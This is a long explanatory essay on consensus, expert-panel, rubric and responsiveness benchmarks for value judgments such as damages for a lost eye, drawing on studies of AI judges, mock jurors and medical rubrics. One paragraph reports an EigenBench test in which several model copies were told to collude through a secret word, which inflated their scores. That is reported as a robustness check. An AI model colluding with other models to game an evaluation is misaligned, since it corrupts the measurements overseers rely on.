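A median gives everyone equal weight. Cultural consensus theory, which Kimball Romney, Susan Weller and William Batchelder set out in 1986, gives more weight to people who seem to know their culture's answers better, without needing an answer key. In its simplest form, the theory assumes that each person knows the culture's answer to a question with probability *D* and otherwise guesses. Two people then agree more often than chance only because both sometimes know the answer. After a correction for chance, their agreement should equal the product of their *D* values.

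Suppose the corrected agreement is .72 between A and B, .45 between A and C, and .40 between B and C. Multiplying the two figures that involve A and dividing by the third gives .81, which is the square of A's *D*. So A knows 90% of the answers. By the same method, B knows 80% and C knows 50%.

The theory assumes that there is one shared set of answers, that people respond independently, and that someone's *D* is the same for every question. Researchers can check the first assumption because, if a community contains two camps, people agree within each camp but not across them, and no set of *D* values fits the data. A benchmark's makers would then know that a single reference answer misrepresents the community. But in this theory, to "know" an answer only means to know what the culture holds. If a culture undervalues the suffering of some group, the theory gives the most weight to the people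 who most reliably do the same.

Dražen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, from 2004, can favour a minority. Everyone answers a question and also predicts how other people will answer. An answer scores well if it is more common than people predicted:

score = log(actual share / predicted share)

The predicted share is a geometric average, and a separate part of the score rewards good predictions. Suppose people are asked whether a man who lost one eye as a child and now loses the other deserves more than twice the usual award for an eye. If 40% say yes and the average prediction was 25%, "yes" scores log(0.40/0.25) = 0.47 in natural logarithms and "no" scores log(0.60/0.75) = −0.22, so the minority answer scores higher. The rationale is that people who have considered total blindness realise that many others won't have, while people who haven't considered it expect nearly everyone to agree with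 them.

Prelec designed the method to reward honest answers. His proof assumes a large sample of people who start from the same beliefs and correctly treat their own opinion as evidence about everyone else's. With Sebastian Seung and John McCoy, he later used the same comparison to pick out correct answers to factual questions. On questions of value, an answer can be more common than people predict because those who hold it are ashamed to say so. If 30% of people privately think a poor man's eye is worth less than a rich man's but hide it, others may predict only 10%, and the method would select the prejudiced answer.

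### Consensus scoring in emotional intelligence tests

Psychologists have used consensus scoring for years in tests of emotional intelligence. In the MSCEIT, a test by John Mayer, Peter Salovey and David Caruso, people judge, for example, how much sadness a face expresses. Under consensus scoring, an answer's score is the share of a large sample that chose it, so "moderate" scores 0.5 if half the sample chose it. The usual defence is that emotional signals are partly conventions, so someone who reads a face as most people do has read it correctly. The same defence could apply to a consensus benchmark for damages if Hans is right that awards express the community's judgment.

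Critics object that consensus scoring can't identify unusually perceptive people. A hard question on an ordinary test is one that few people get right, but consensus scoring gives little credit to any answer that few people choose. The test therefore has no hard questions, and the most typical person gets the highest score.

The results can also depend on whose answers serve as the reference. In 2001, Richard Roberts, Moshe Zeidner and Gerald Matthews gave 704 people an earlier test by Mayer's group and found that consensus scoring and expert scoring led to contradictory conclusions. Mayer and his colleagues reported that the two methods agreed much more closely on the later test. This is some evidence that the scoring is reliable, but experts and the public may agree because they share the same conventions.

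### Models that judge one another

AI models can also serve as the crowd. *EigenBench* (Chang, Piff and colleagues, 2025) measures how well models follow a written list of values, called a constitution, such as one for "universal kindness". Two models answer the same question, often one from the online forum AskReddit, without knowing how their answers will be judged. Another model reads the constitution, comments on each answer, and picks the better one or declares a tie. It judges the pair in both orders, and if its preference flips with the order, the result counts as a tie.

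From tens of thousands of such comparisons, a statistical model works out how much each judge trusts every model, as shares that add up to 1. The final score is a weighted average of these shares, in which judges with higher scores get more weight. Since the weights depend on the scores and the scores on the weights, a program repeats the calculation until the numbers settle. Here is an invented example:

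| | Trust in A | Trust in B | Trust in C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | .50 | .40 | .10 |
| Judge B | .50 | .40 | .10 |
| Judge C | .20 | .20 | .60 |
| Plain average | .40 | .33 | .27 |
| Weighted score | .44 | .36 | .20 |

Model C rates its own answers highly but the other judges don't, so its votes get less weight. This weighting makes sense only if models that behave better are also better judges. The researchers think that is probably true of kindness but perhaps not of plain speaking.

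The method was also tested on questions with known answers. Fifteen models judged one another's answers to 448 questions from GPQA, a graduate-level science benchmark, without seeing the answer key. The resulting ranking had 93 of the 105 pairs of models in the right order and the four weakest models in exactly the right places. Among the eight strongest, though, 9 of the 28 pairs were in the wrong order. The best model, which answered 84% of the questions correctly, came third, and one that answered 73% correctly came first.

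This is good evidence that a crowd of models can recover much of the truth on questions that have a correct answer, but it is weaker evidence about kindness or fairness. Models can agree on a correct answer in chemistry because the evidence supports it, but they may agree about fairness simply because they learned from similar text.

The researchers also compared the models with seven human judges, some of whom co-wrote the paper. The average distance was .3133 between two people's scores and .3130 between a person's and a model's. But the formula for the first figure includes each person's distance from themselves, which is always zero. Without those zeros, the average is about .366, so people were closer to the models than to one another. Noise probably explains part of this, because each person judged only about 50 scenarios and comparing two people combines the noise in both sets of scores.

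Someone could also manipulate the scores by adding participants that collude. In another test, the researchers told up to five copies of a model to use a secret word and to prefer answers that contained it. The copies' scores rose quickly as their number grew, but the three honest participants' scores hardly changed relative to each other.

### Consensus across languages

*Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents X-Value, a benchmark for which people supplied most of the judgments. It contains 4,750 question-answer pairs in 14 languages on public issues such as migration and religious freedom. Native speakers first classify each issue as consensus, if people share a legal, scientific or moral standard on it, or pluralism, if they don't. An answer on a consensus issue has to uphold the shared standard, while one on a pluralism issue has to respect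 local laws and feelings, include the main viewpoints and avoid pushing one of them. Every answer then gets a pass or a fail.

Requiring balanced answers to disputed questions lets a benchmark have an answer key without taking a side on each one. But this requirement is itself a value judgment, and the key depends heavily on who decides which issues are disputed. Two native speakers label each item, and a third settles their differences. If the labels can't be reconciled, the researchers replace the item, so the sharpest disagreements never enter the benchmark.

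Models also influenced the labels. When at least four of five models flagged an answer that people had approved, the annotators had to review it again. Two of those five, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, were also among the ten frontier models that the researchers then tested.

When the prompt only defined appropriate values, the ten models matched between 69% and 76% of the labels. That is only about 4 to 11 percentage points better than a program that failed every answer, since the reported accuracies imply that about 65% of the answers are labelled as fails. With a detailed checklist, the models matched between 74% and 83%.

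The checklist also changed the kind of mistakes the models made. With it, GPT-5.2 caught 95% of the bad answers, up from 58%, but passed only 37% of the good ones, down from 92%. Its overall accuracy rose by less than five points, which doesn't show how much stricter it had become.

### Models as mock jurors

Companies now sell simulated juries to trial lawyers. The right target for these juries is clearly what real jurors think, whether or not it is fair. Harrington and Stillwell (2026), in *Michael Scott Is Not a Juror*, asked roughly 1,200 Americans to rate how incriminating a confession was from 0 to 10. They gave three models each person's sex, ethnicity, politics, income and education, and asked the models to answer as that person. The average error was 2.52 points for GPT-4.1, 2.93 for Gemini 2.5 and 3.36 for Claude Sonnet 4. The people's own ratings were on average 2.03 points from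 their group's mean, and Harrington and Stillwell conclude that even the best model is less consistent than real jurors.

This comparison may be unfair to the models. The design suggests that each model's error is its distance from the matching person's rating. If so, a program could get an error of 2.03 by always giving the group's mean, without simulating anyone. A better comparison would be with another juror picked at random. If the ratings roughly follow a bell curve, two random people differ on average by √2 times the average distance from the mean, or about 2.87 points. By that standard, GPT-4.1 did a little better than a random juror and Gemini did about as well. Claude did worse, largely because its ratings were 2.34 points too low on average.

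How well models match people can also depend on the question. In *Large language models (LLMs) as jurors*, Sun, Zappalà and colleagues (2025) collected 2,304 responses from OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to a sexual assault case. On average, the models put the probability of guilt at 64%, close to the human average of 59%. But they returned guilty verdicts only 21% of the time, compared with 49% for people. They seem to have required more certainty before convicting, which one could see as taking "beyond reasonable doubt" more seriously.

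A model that closely matches people's judgments also reproduces their faults. In the same study, both people and models were biased against White defendants, and a consensus benchmark would reward the models for sharing that bias. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) reports that juries of models stick to early impressions and decide partly by ideology, much as psychologists have found in people. Reproducing these faults is useful in a simulated jury but not in a system that gives advice.

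### When the system is wiser than the crowd

The main objection to consensus benchmarks is that they penalise a system for being wiser than the people who supplied the reference answers. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o a war crimes appeal that earlier researchers had given to 31 American federal judges. Some versions made the defendant more sympathetic, which is legally irrelevant. The judges were influenced by sympathy, but GPT-4o followed precedent regardless, as students had done in the same experiment. If the judges supplied the reference answers, GPT-4o would lose points for applying the law correctly.

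A model that disagrees with people doesn't necessarily have better judgment. UNC School of Law's *AI Jury Finds Teen Not Guilty in Mock Trial* describes a mock trial in which ChatGPT, Claude and Grok unanimously acquitted a teenager of robbery. The judge in the real case it was based on had found the defendant guilty. Either the judge or the models could have been wrong.

The best reply to the objection is that a crowd can be wrong and still be good enough to sort systems that are more wrong. Let *R* be the reference answer and *T* the target, and suppose that System A's answer is a distance *a* from *R* and System B's is a distance *b*. System A is then certain to be closer to the target if

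*b* − *a* > 2 × |*R* − *T*|

Suppose one is confident that the crowd's median is within $200,000 of a fair award. If A is $50,000 from the median and B is $600,000 from it, A is more accurate wherever the fair award lies in that range, because the $550,000 difference between their distances is more than twice $200,000. If B is only $300,000 from the median, the difference is just $250,000, so B could be more accurate.

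Consensus can identify bad systems, but it can't reliably rank systems that are about as accurate as the crowd. The GPQA results fit this, since the models' consensus ranked the weakest models perfectly and the strongest ones poorly. This conclusion assumes that the crowd's error is limited, which can't be established from the crowd's own answers. Someone who thinks that juries undervalue pain by a factor of ten has no reason to accept that assumption.

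A system wiser than the consensus could perhaps persuade people to change their minds. Testers could show people the system's reasons without revealing their source, then check whether people move towards its answer. They would also need to show other people equally well-written reasons for a different answer, because otherwise the test might only measure how persuasive the system is.

### Whose consensus counts

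*Can AI Jurors Perform Better than Humans?* identifies the people in Sun and colleagues' comparison as 752 university students from an earlier experiment, so they were not a cross-section of jurors. The models gave guilty verdicts at a lower rate than these students, but older people might have convicted more or less often than the students did. Harrington and Stillwell recruited people who matched the jury-eligible population in age, sex, ethnicity and politics, but not in income or education.

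A small change in who takes part can completely change the reference answer. In the earlier example, one community considers $300,000 fair for a lost eye and the other considers $700,000 fair. The median is $300,000 if 55% of the sample comes from the first community, but $700,000 if 45% does. The mean moves only from $480,000 to $520,000, but hardly anyone in either community would call those figures fair.

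A benchmark could instead have a separate reference answer for each community. This would also reveal differences that an overall score hides. Harrington and Stillwell found, for example, that Claude and Gemini in particular made larger errors when they simulated Black, Hispanic, poorer and less educated jurors. But then someone has to decide which community's answer applies. For an injury claim, the location of the court settles that. For a chatbot with users all over the world, nothing comparable does. When Chen and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro judge 500 answers as people from ten different countries might, some pairs of countries agreed on fewer than 70% of them. (These were a model's guesses about national attitudes, so real disagreement could be larger or smaller.)

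Even a representative sample of 200 adults would include few people, if any, who have lost an eye, so nearly everyone in it would be putting a figure on a loss they can only imagine. People who have lived with the injury know far more about it, but some will have adapted so well that they would name a lower figure than someone who has never had it.

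## Benchmarks built on expert panels

Expert benchmarks use reference answers from people with long experience of similar cases instead of from the public. Few people have a basis for deciding how much compensation a lost eye deserves, but a judge who has spent twenty years on injury claims can compare it with the burns, lost fingers and broken backs of earlier cases.

### How a panel becomes a reference

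A benchmark's makers first have to decide who counts as an expert. For questions about legal damages, they might choose trial judges or injury lawyers. For ethics, they usually choose people by academic training. *MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 1,000 moral dilemmas, relies on 53 people with a doctorate related to moral philosophy or equivalent experience. Just over half lived in the United States, and almost three-quarters were men. Nobody has a record of which philosophers' moral judgments turned out to be right, so benchmark makers can't choose them by past accuracy, as a weather service could choose forecasters.

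The panel's members then judge the cases alone, for the same reason that members of a crowd do. Experts are expensive, so only two or three may judge each case, and one odd answer affects the result far more than it would among 200. To keep the answers comparable, the benchmark's makers usually write a rubric, either a list of criteria or a description of what each score means. A rubric for the lost eye case might include a criterion for whether an answer takes account of the man's age and the health of his other eye.

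*PatientAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that deal with patients, used a panel of eight clinicians to check the language models that do its grading. Three clinicians scored clinical matters such as safety, and five scored practical ones such as whether the agent completed its task. They rated 75 conversations from 1 to 5, with two to four clinicians for each score. They first did three practice rounds, and after each one the researchers analysed where the clinicians and the models disagreed. Practice helps people use a scale in the same way, but it may also have made these clinicians more likely to agree with the models they were about to check.

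Some disagreements always remain. The benchmark's makers can average the answers, take a majority vote, let another expert decide, or have the panel talk until it agrees. Discussion sharply raised the highest dollar awards in the Phoenix experiment, so it's a risky choice for damages. Careful makers would also publish the individual answers, because a single figure can hide a split panel.

The makers also report how well the experts agreed. Counting agreements isn't enough because people agree partly by chance. Cohen's kappa, a common statistic for two people who sort cases into categories, corrects for this:

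κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means that two judges agreed no more often than they would by chance, and a kappa of 1 means that they always agreed. Two judges might label 100 settlement offers as fair or unfair and agree on 80 of them. If each judge calls half of the offers fair, chance agreement is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, and kappa is 0.3/0.5 = 0.60. If each calls 85 of them fair, chance agreement is 0.85² + 0.15² = 0.745, and kappa is 0.055/0.255 = 0.22. Kappa is lower in the second case because judges who each call 85 offers fair would agree on about 75 of the 100 by chance.

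Kappa in this form treats $490,000 and $500,000 as a plain disagreement, so it doesn't suit awards. Researchers can use an intraclass correlation instead, which is the share of the variance that comes from differences between cases:

ICC = variance between cases / (variance between cases + variance between judges of the same case)

With a standard deviation of $200,000 between cases and $150,000 between judges, this gives 4/(4 + 2.25) = 0.64.

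Some measures are much more lenient. *PatientAgentBench* counts the models as agreeing with the clinicians when the models' score is within one point of the clinicians' average. Two people who each picked a whole number from 1 to 5 at random would be within one point of each other 52% of the time.

Experts often agree less than one might expect. *A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models* (2026) cites one medical benchmark on which clinicians' ratings had an intraclass correlation of 0.43, and another on which doctors gave a final diagnosis the same score only 52.6% of the time. Medicine has a good deal of evidence on the matters these doctors were judging, while judges who decide how much money an eye is worth have less.

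High agreement wouldn't settle the matter either, because experts who trained together can share mistakes. If the errors of *n* judges correlate at ρ, their average is only as accurate as the average of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent judges. With a correlation of 0.3, ten judges are worth 2.7 independent ones, and even a thousand are worth no more than 3.3. Nobody can calculate ρ without knowing the target, and a high kappa doesn't reveal it.

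### Judges, jurors and lawyers

Roselle Wissler, Allen Hart and Michael Saks compared experts with ordinary people in *Decisionmaking About General Damages* (1999). They surveyed jurors, judges, plaintiffs' lawyers and defence lawyers in two American states about 62 injuries. The respondents rated the severity of injuries and gave the awards they thought appropriate. The researchers then calculated how closely awards followed severity.

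| Correlation between severity and award | Jurors | Judges |
|---|---|---|
| Across injuries | .83 | .88 |
| Across individual respondents | .38 | .65 |

The first row shows the correlation between a group's average severity rating and its average award for each injury, calculated from 62 pairs of averages. The second row shows the correlation between individuals' own ratings and awards. A hypothetical example, in which two jurors rate three injuries at 2, 4 and 6 for severity, shows why the results differ so much.

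| | Severity 2 | Severity 4 | Severity 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juror A | $50,000 | $100,000 | $150,000 |
| Juror B | $250,000 | $500,000 | $750,000 |
| Average | $150,000 | $300,000 | $450,000 |

Both jurors are perfectly consistent, and their average awards correlate with severity at 1. But the six individual awards correlate with severity at only .49, because B awards five times as much as A in every case. Averaging hides the difference between their private moduli, along with any other individual noise.

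As groups, jurors and judges are almost equally good at giving more for worse injuries, but individual judges are much more consistent than individual jurors. Severity accounts for 42% of the variance in individual judges' awards and 14% in individual jurors' awards, based on the squared correlations. Judges' awards still vary widely. Knowing how severe a judge thinks an injury is reduces the typical error in predicting that judge's award by only 24%, compared with about 8% for a juror.

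A benchmark's makers could average several jurors' awards instead of relying on one judge. If the severity ratings are exact and the errors in the awards are independent, the Spearman-Brown formula implies that the average of about five jurors' awards would track severity as well as one judge's award. At 30 cents per judgment, five jurors cost $1.50, which is less than a judge's time costs.

This fits the idea that expertise in damages is mainly a steadier use of the money scale. Judges know what other courts have awarded, which gives them something like a shared modulus, or reference point for the scale. Bavli and Mozer showed that a list of past awards can also make ordinary people's awards less scattered. If judges had better values, they would probably disagree with jurors about which injuries deserve more. The four correlations can't rule out such disagreement, because each group's awards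 could closely follow its own severity ratings even if the groups ranked the injuries differently. A direct test would compare the two groups' rankings, then give some jurors a list of past awards and measure how much this reduces the remaining gap.

Lawyers also know past awards, but plaintiffs' lawyers and defence lawyers each mostly argue for one side. If plaintiffs' lawyers valued every injury at twice the figure that defence lawyers gave, both groups would rank the injuries in the same order, but the amounts in the reference answers would depend on which group the benchmark's makers hired. Judges don't have a client, though irrelevant figures, such as a court's minimum claim, still influence their awards.

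### Whether moral experts exist

People can be experts on what courts award, but philosophers disagree about whether anyone can be an expert on what is right or fair. Peter Singer argued in *Moral Experts* (1972) that some people can, because moral questions often depend on facts that take time to gather and on arguments that are easy to get wrong. He reasoned that someone who knows the concepts, can spot a bad inference and has time to think should reach sound conclusions more often than someone without these advantages.

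Sarah McGrath's *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011) raises the concern that we can't independently check whether a supposed moral expert is reliable. We trust a weather forecaster because we can compare the forecast with the next day's weather. We have no such check on moral judgments, so we can only compare the expert's answers with our own, which assumes that ours are good.

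Singer could reply that we have reason to expect careful thinkers to do better even if we can't measure by how much. That is plausible where errors come from missing facts or confusion, but less so where someone starts from a mistaken intuition, because skill in argument may then only make the mistake easier to defend. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman (2012) found in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* that the order of a set of moral dilemmas affected professional philosophers' judgments about as much as other people's, so the philosophers' training hadn't protected them from a very simple kind of error.

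McGrath's objection is strongest against an expert's final verdict and weaker against the considerations behind it. If an assessor overlooks that the injured man's other eye is failing too, almost anyone will recognise the omission once somebody points it out. But a philosopher who values the eye at $800,000 rather than $500,000 can't point to a similar omission. So there's a decent case for consulting experts about which facts matter when setting damages, but a much weaker one for treating their figure as correct.

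### When a model follows the law more closely than judges

A panel of judges makes a strange answer key if its members don't decide cases the way judges are supposed to. In *Judge AI*, the war crimes study by Posner and Saran, GPT-4o followed precedent while 31 federal judges responded to sympathy. Posner and Saran also tried to prompt the model to decide more like a human judge, but failed. They later suggested that GPT-4o might have learned the "official story" that judges only apply the law, or that its developers might have trained it to respect legal rules.

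For the next experiment in *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-5, a 2025 model, the materials from a study of 61 federal judges by Daniel Klerman and Holger Spamann. In the case, a woman suffers severe injuries as a passenger in her friend's car, and a court sets her general damages at $750,000. Kansas law caps general damages at $250,000, and Nebraska law has no cap. The judges had 50 minutes to decide which state's law applied.

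Klerman and Spamann varied three things, which gave eight versions of the case. Some judges sat in Wyoming, where a firm rule selects the law of the state where the accident happened. Others sat in South Dakota, where the court applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which the researchers designed to be the state where both people lived. They also swapped the accident state and the home state, and made either the injured woman or the driver more sympathetic.

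Posner and Saran ran each version 25 times with GPT-5, and it followed the law in all 200 runs. The judges followed it 52% of the time. The differences that Posner and Saran report between GPT-5 and the judges give these shares of judges who followed the law:

| Court and facts | Result under the law | Claimant more sympathetic | Defendant more sympathetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming, accident in Nebraska | No cap | 100% | 75% |
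| Wyoming, accident in Kansas | Cap | 33% | 100% |
| South Dakota, both live in Nebraska | No cap | 54% | 75% |
| South Dakota, both live in Kansas | Cap | 18% | 33% |

The 52% figure slightly understates how often the judges followed the law. If every version counts equally, they followed it 61% of the time, with an average of 77% in Wyoming and 45% in South Dakota. These averages give 52% overall only if about 14 of the 61 judges were in the Wyoming group, so most judges faced the looser South Dakota standard, and each Wyoming percentage is based on only a few judges.

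The judges also applied the cap less often than the law required, in 31% of cases rather than 46%. Posner and Saran attribute this to judges thinking it unjust to leave a badly injured woman with a third of her compensation. That fits the table, where the judges on average followed the law in 76% of cases that required no cap and 46% of cases that required one. But they imposed a cap in the other 24% of cases that required none. A dislike of caps can't explain those decisions, so confusion or haste probably also played a part. The sympathetic details made no statistically detectable difference, unlike in the war crimes case.

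If a benchmark used the majority decision of the judges in each version as its answer key, GPT-5 would be marked wrong on three of the eight versions, those where the law required a cap and most judges refused to apply it. It would score 62.5% for answers that the experiment's designers consider flawless. Some older models, including GPT-4o, might score higher because they avoided the cap more like the judges did.

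It's hard to see how GPT-5 made an error in the Wyoming case. The task was to say which state's law applied, and the rule leaves little room for argument. A judge who chooses Nebraska law to spare the woman the cap may have a decent motive but has answered that question wrongly.

South Dakota is less clear because Posner and Saran are not certain that its standard always points to the state where both people live, and a judge may have used the discretion that a vague standard gives. They also take seriously the legal realist view that judges bend rules for moral and practical reasons, and that doing so helps the law develop and keep public acceptance. On that view, a system that never bends a rule could be worse at judging, even with a perfect score for following the law.

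What would be fair to an injured person can differ from what she can recover in court. In this case the court had already judged $750,000 to be fair, and moving the accident across a state border doesn't change how much the woman suffered, though it could limit her recovery to $250,000. If a benchmark asks a system only what would be fair but takes its answer key from judges who were deciding what she could recover, it will penalise good answers. Asking the judges both questions about every case would avoid this. It would also show whether a judge who refused to apply the cap had misread the law or had chosen to depart from it.

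### Rubrics for moral and medical answers

In several recent benchmarks, experts specify what a good answer should contain instead of giving a verdict. For each dilemma in *MoReBench*, one expert wrote at least 20 criteria and weighted them from +3 for something critically important to −3 for something critically harmful. A second expert and the research team reviewed the list. The criteria test, for example, whether an answer identifies the relevant considerations, explains how they weigh against each other and avoids harmful advice. A language model checks each answer against every criterion, and the weights determine the score.

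Two experts who checked the same answers against the criteria had a kappa of 0.75, which is good agreement, but it covers only whether an answer met a given criterion. Two philosophers could agree that an answer mentions loyalty to a friend while disagreeing about whether loyalty matters. The second expert also edited the first one's list instead of writing another from scratch, so the project did not measure how similar two independent lists would be.

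Chiu and colleagues tested whether the rubrics favour one conclusion. For 30 dilemmas, some experts wrote a good argument of about 500 words for one course of action, and others wrote one for the alternative. The two sets scored 0.53 and 0.55 out of 1. With only 30 dilemmas, the test could have missed a modest preference for one side, but it would probably have revealed a large one. Because essays that experts had written to be good got little more than half marks, a score near 0.5 doesn't necessarily mean that an argument is poor.

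Scores depend heavily on how the criteria are worded. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) scored 13 models on the 500 public dilemmas and found an average of 70.9 out of 100. They then looked for criteria that broke the benchmark's instruction to include only what most good answers would contain. Some criteria required a particular line of argument or combined several requirements. GPT-5.4 proposed new wording for these, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed it. With 44% of the criteria changed, the average rose to 89.3.

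Zhu and Lazar conclude that models reason better about morality than the original scores suggested. But an easier test would also raise every model's score, and two of the models tested had helped rewrite this one. As with damages, the ranking was more stable than the scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 stayed in the top three places and the same three models stayed in the bottom three, while the models in between changed places.

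The ranking is odd, though, because Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, scored 69.7 on the original criteria, almost the same as GPT-5.4 with 70.2. Chiu and colleagues had already found that small models often beat larger ones from the same family, possibly because the small models wrote out more of their reasoning and so met more criteria. When Zhu and Lazar asked models to write rubrics, those from three leading models covered 84% to 89% of the experts' points, and one from a model with only three billion parameters covered 81%.

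This is probably because a checklist mostly rewards naming the relevant considerations, which is fairly easy. An answer about the lost eye could earn nearly every mark by mentioning the man's age, his loss of depth perception and the risk to his other eye, and still award him $10. A rubric could include a criterion for the amount, such as "between $300,000 and $700,000", but the experts would then have to justify that range, which is the problem the rubric was supposed to avoid.

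OpenAI's HealthBench applies the same method to medical conversations, using rubrics that physicians wrote. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a network of more than 260 physicians in 60 countries who help the company define good answers. To see how well graders apply the rubrics, researchers can use a set of model answers. Two to five physicians checked each of these answers against shared criteria.

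The usual measure is macro F1. For the label "met", F1 combines the share of a grader's "met" labels that a physician agrees with and the share of the physician's "met" labels that the grader also gives. Macro F1 averages this with the same figure for "not met", and random guessing is expected to score at most 0.5. *MeditronFO* (2026) reports that physicians scored 0.672 against one another, while the language model Gemma-4-31B scored 0.698 against the physicians. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) reports 0.707 for GPT-4.1 on a sample of the same data. A grader can score higher just by always giving the most typical answer, so these results don't necessarily mean that the models understand the criteria better than doctors do.

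The original HealthBench no longer separates the best systems well. *InclusionMed* (2026), a project that compares medical benchmarks, dropped it in November 2026 because eight recent models scored too similarly. It kept HealthBench Professional, a harder set of 525 cases based on clinicians' own questions. At least three physicians wrote and revised each rubric over three phases, according to the *HealthBench Professional* abstract. On this benchmark, the ten models that ranked highest across *InclusionMed*'s five benchmarks all did better at communicating with patients than at making clinical decisions.

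On HealthBench Professional, models beat doctors by the doctors' own criteria. Becker's *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* reports that GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 in OpenAI's version of ChatGPT for clinicians and 48.1 on its own, while physicians with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7. Newer models have since succeeded both systems. The results call for caution because OpenAI built the benchmark and tested its own models on it. But about a third of the examples come from physicians who were looking for the models' weaknesses, and hard conversations are over-represented. This selection should have lowered the models' scores more than the doctors'.

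This result partly answers the complaint that a benchmark can't detect when a system is wiser than the people who wrote it. Several physicians who spend hours on a rubric can list more than any one of them would think to include in a reply, and they can recognise a good point they would not have made. A panel that sets a single sum for the loss of an eye has no similar way to recognise a better figure.

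### Preferring an answer and its being correct

Another method is to show people two answers and ask which is better. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion et al., 2025) compared advice from GPT-4o with advice from The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. Americans rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct.

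The word "perceived" in the title matters because a high rating for correctness means that the advice seemed correct to the readers, who had no answer key either. Advice can seem correct because it is, but also because it is warm, fluent or close to what the reader already thought. An injured man offered $300,000 to settle will probably prefer an adviser who calls the offer an insult to one who calls it reasonable, even if the second adviser is right and the man goes on to lose at trial.

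In medicine, the gap between preference and correctness is easier to narrow because a second doctor can verify some mistakes, such as a missed warning sign, from the conversation, whatever the answer's style. In a study of 3,500 responses that OpenAI describes, a panel of physicians rated answers from GPT-5.5 Instant higher than answers written by other physicians. The panel rated communication as well as accuracy, so some of the model's lead may come from clearer writing. But the panel also found that the model missed fewer warning signs and failed to refer patients for care less often than the physicians did.

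Moral advice has fewer checks of this kind, but researchers could separate the advice from the prose. They could have GPT-4o write up the ethicist's conclusions and reasons, have the ethicist write up the model's, and ask new readers to rate these two versions along with the two originals. If readers favored GPT-4o's writing regardless of whose advice it presented, they would mostly be rewarding style. If they favored the model's advice regardless of who wrote it up, they would be responding to its conclusions, and the ratings would amount to a consensus benchmark with the readers as the crowd.

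## Testing whether answers respond to what should matter

A responsiveness test doesn't need a reference answer, such as a crowd's median or a panel's verdict, which can be wrong. The tester changes one fact in a case and checks that the system's answer changes if the fact is relevant and stays the same if it isn't. For example, a man who lost an eye and broke his wrist shouldn't get less compensation than he would for the eye alone, and the tester can check this without knowing the right amount for an eye. Economists have used tests like this for decades because they often have to value things that nobody sells.

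### How economists check values they can't observe

Suppose a government wants to know what a cleaner river is worth to the people who live near it. Economists can describe the improvement in a survey and ask people whether they would pay a certain amount for it, a method called contingent valuation. They want to learn each person's willingness to pay, *W*, which is the most the person could give up for the improvement without ending up worse off. If *v* measures how well off someone is with a given water quality and income, *W* is the sum for which

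*v*(old quality, income) = *v*(new quality, income − *W*)

This target is precisely defined, but as Bishop and Boyle (2018) point out in *Reliability and Validity in Nonmarket Valuation*, nobody can observe it, because being indifferent between two situations is a state of mind. Economists therefore look for indirect evidence, which Bishop and Boyle sort into three kinds of validity.

Content validity is how well a study's procedures suit what it is meant to measure. A survey that asks people to value a river but describes it confusingly has low content validity, because people fill the gaps with their own assumptions and end up valuing different things.

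Construct validity is the degree to which the answers behave as the true values should. One part is convergent validity, the agreement between different methods. Bishop and Boyle cite a comparison in which survey values averaged 0.89 times the values economists inferred from people's behaviour, such as their trips to a lake. Such agreement is encouraging, but both methods could be wrong in the same direction. The other part is theoretical validity, the degree to which answers vary as theory predicts. For example, fewer people should accept a higher price, and richer people should usually be willing to pay more.

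Criterion validity is agreement with a measure that researchers already trust more, usually real payments. In one analysis of 28 studies, the median survey value was 1.35 times what people actually paid, and the mean was 2.6 times because a few surveys gave far higher values. Bishop and Boyle think such comparisons are unfair to good surveys, since many surveys stressed that nobody would have to pay, which gave people little reason to answer carefully.

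A lost eye has no market price to compare with a model's valuation, so Alexander and Kling suggest checking whether the model's actions match its statements. A tester could ask the model whether $300,000 is a fair settlement for a man who lost an eye, then have it negotiate on his behalf and see whether it accepts that amount.

The best-known check of theoretical validity is the scope test, which rests on the principle that people should value a good at least as highly as any part of it. After the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989, governments commissioned surveys to estimate what the public had lost, and Exxon's experts attacked the method. NOAA, the American government's ocean agency, then set up a panel led by two Nobel laureates. The panel required surveys to demonstrate "responsiveness to the scope of the environmental insult", which economists came to call a scope test, according to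 *Was the NOAA Panel Correct About Contingent Valuation?*

William Desvousges and others had asked people what they would pay to stop migratory birds from dying in oil-filled ponds. On average, people offered as much to save 2,000 birds as to save 20,000 or 200,000. The survey also described 2,000 birds as much less than 1% of the population and 200,000 as about 2%, so people may have thought of both as a small share. Strictly, their answers pass the scope test, because they didn't offer less for more birds. But the panel had objected to "inadequate" responsiveness, and theory settles the size of the change much less firmly than its direction. Economists still disagreed about what "inadequate" meant more than twenty years later, when Chapman, Bishop and colleagues (2016), in *On the adequacy of scope test results*, responded to criteria that Desvousges and two co-authors had proposed.

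### Six models advise a household on a water tax

In October 2026, Alexander and Kling reported giving a survey of this kind to six language models. Vossler and others, who published the original in 2023, asked households in three American river basins to vote on policies to improve the water's ecological condition. Each policy would charge households a yearly tax for five years. The survey graded the water from Level 1, its natural state, to Level 6, extreme degradation.

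The three possible improvements were raising every area by one level, raising every area below Level 3 to Level 3, and raising every area below Level 2 to Level 2. Level 2 is better than Level 3, so the Level 2 policy does everything the Level 3 policy does and more, and should be worth at least as much. Each improvement could apply to the household's own watershed (the land that drains into its river), to a distant watershed of the same size, or to the whole study region, which includes the home watershed and is about 25 times its size.

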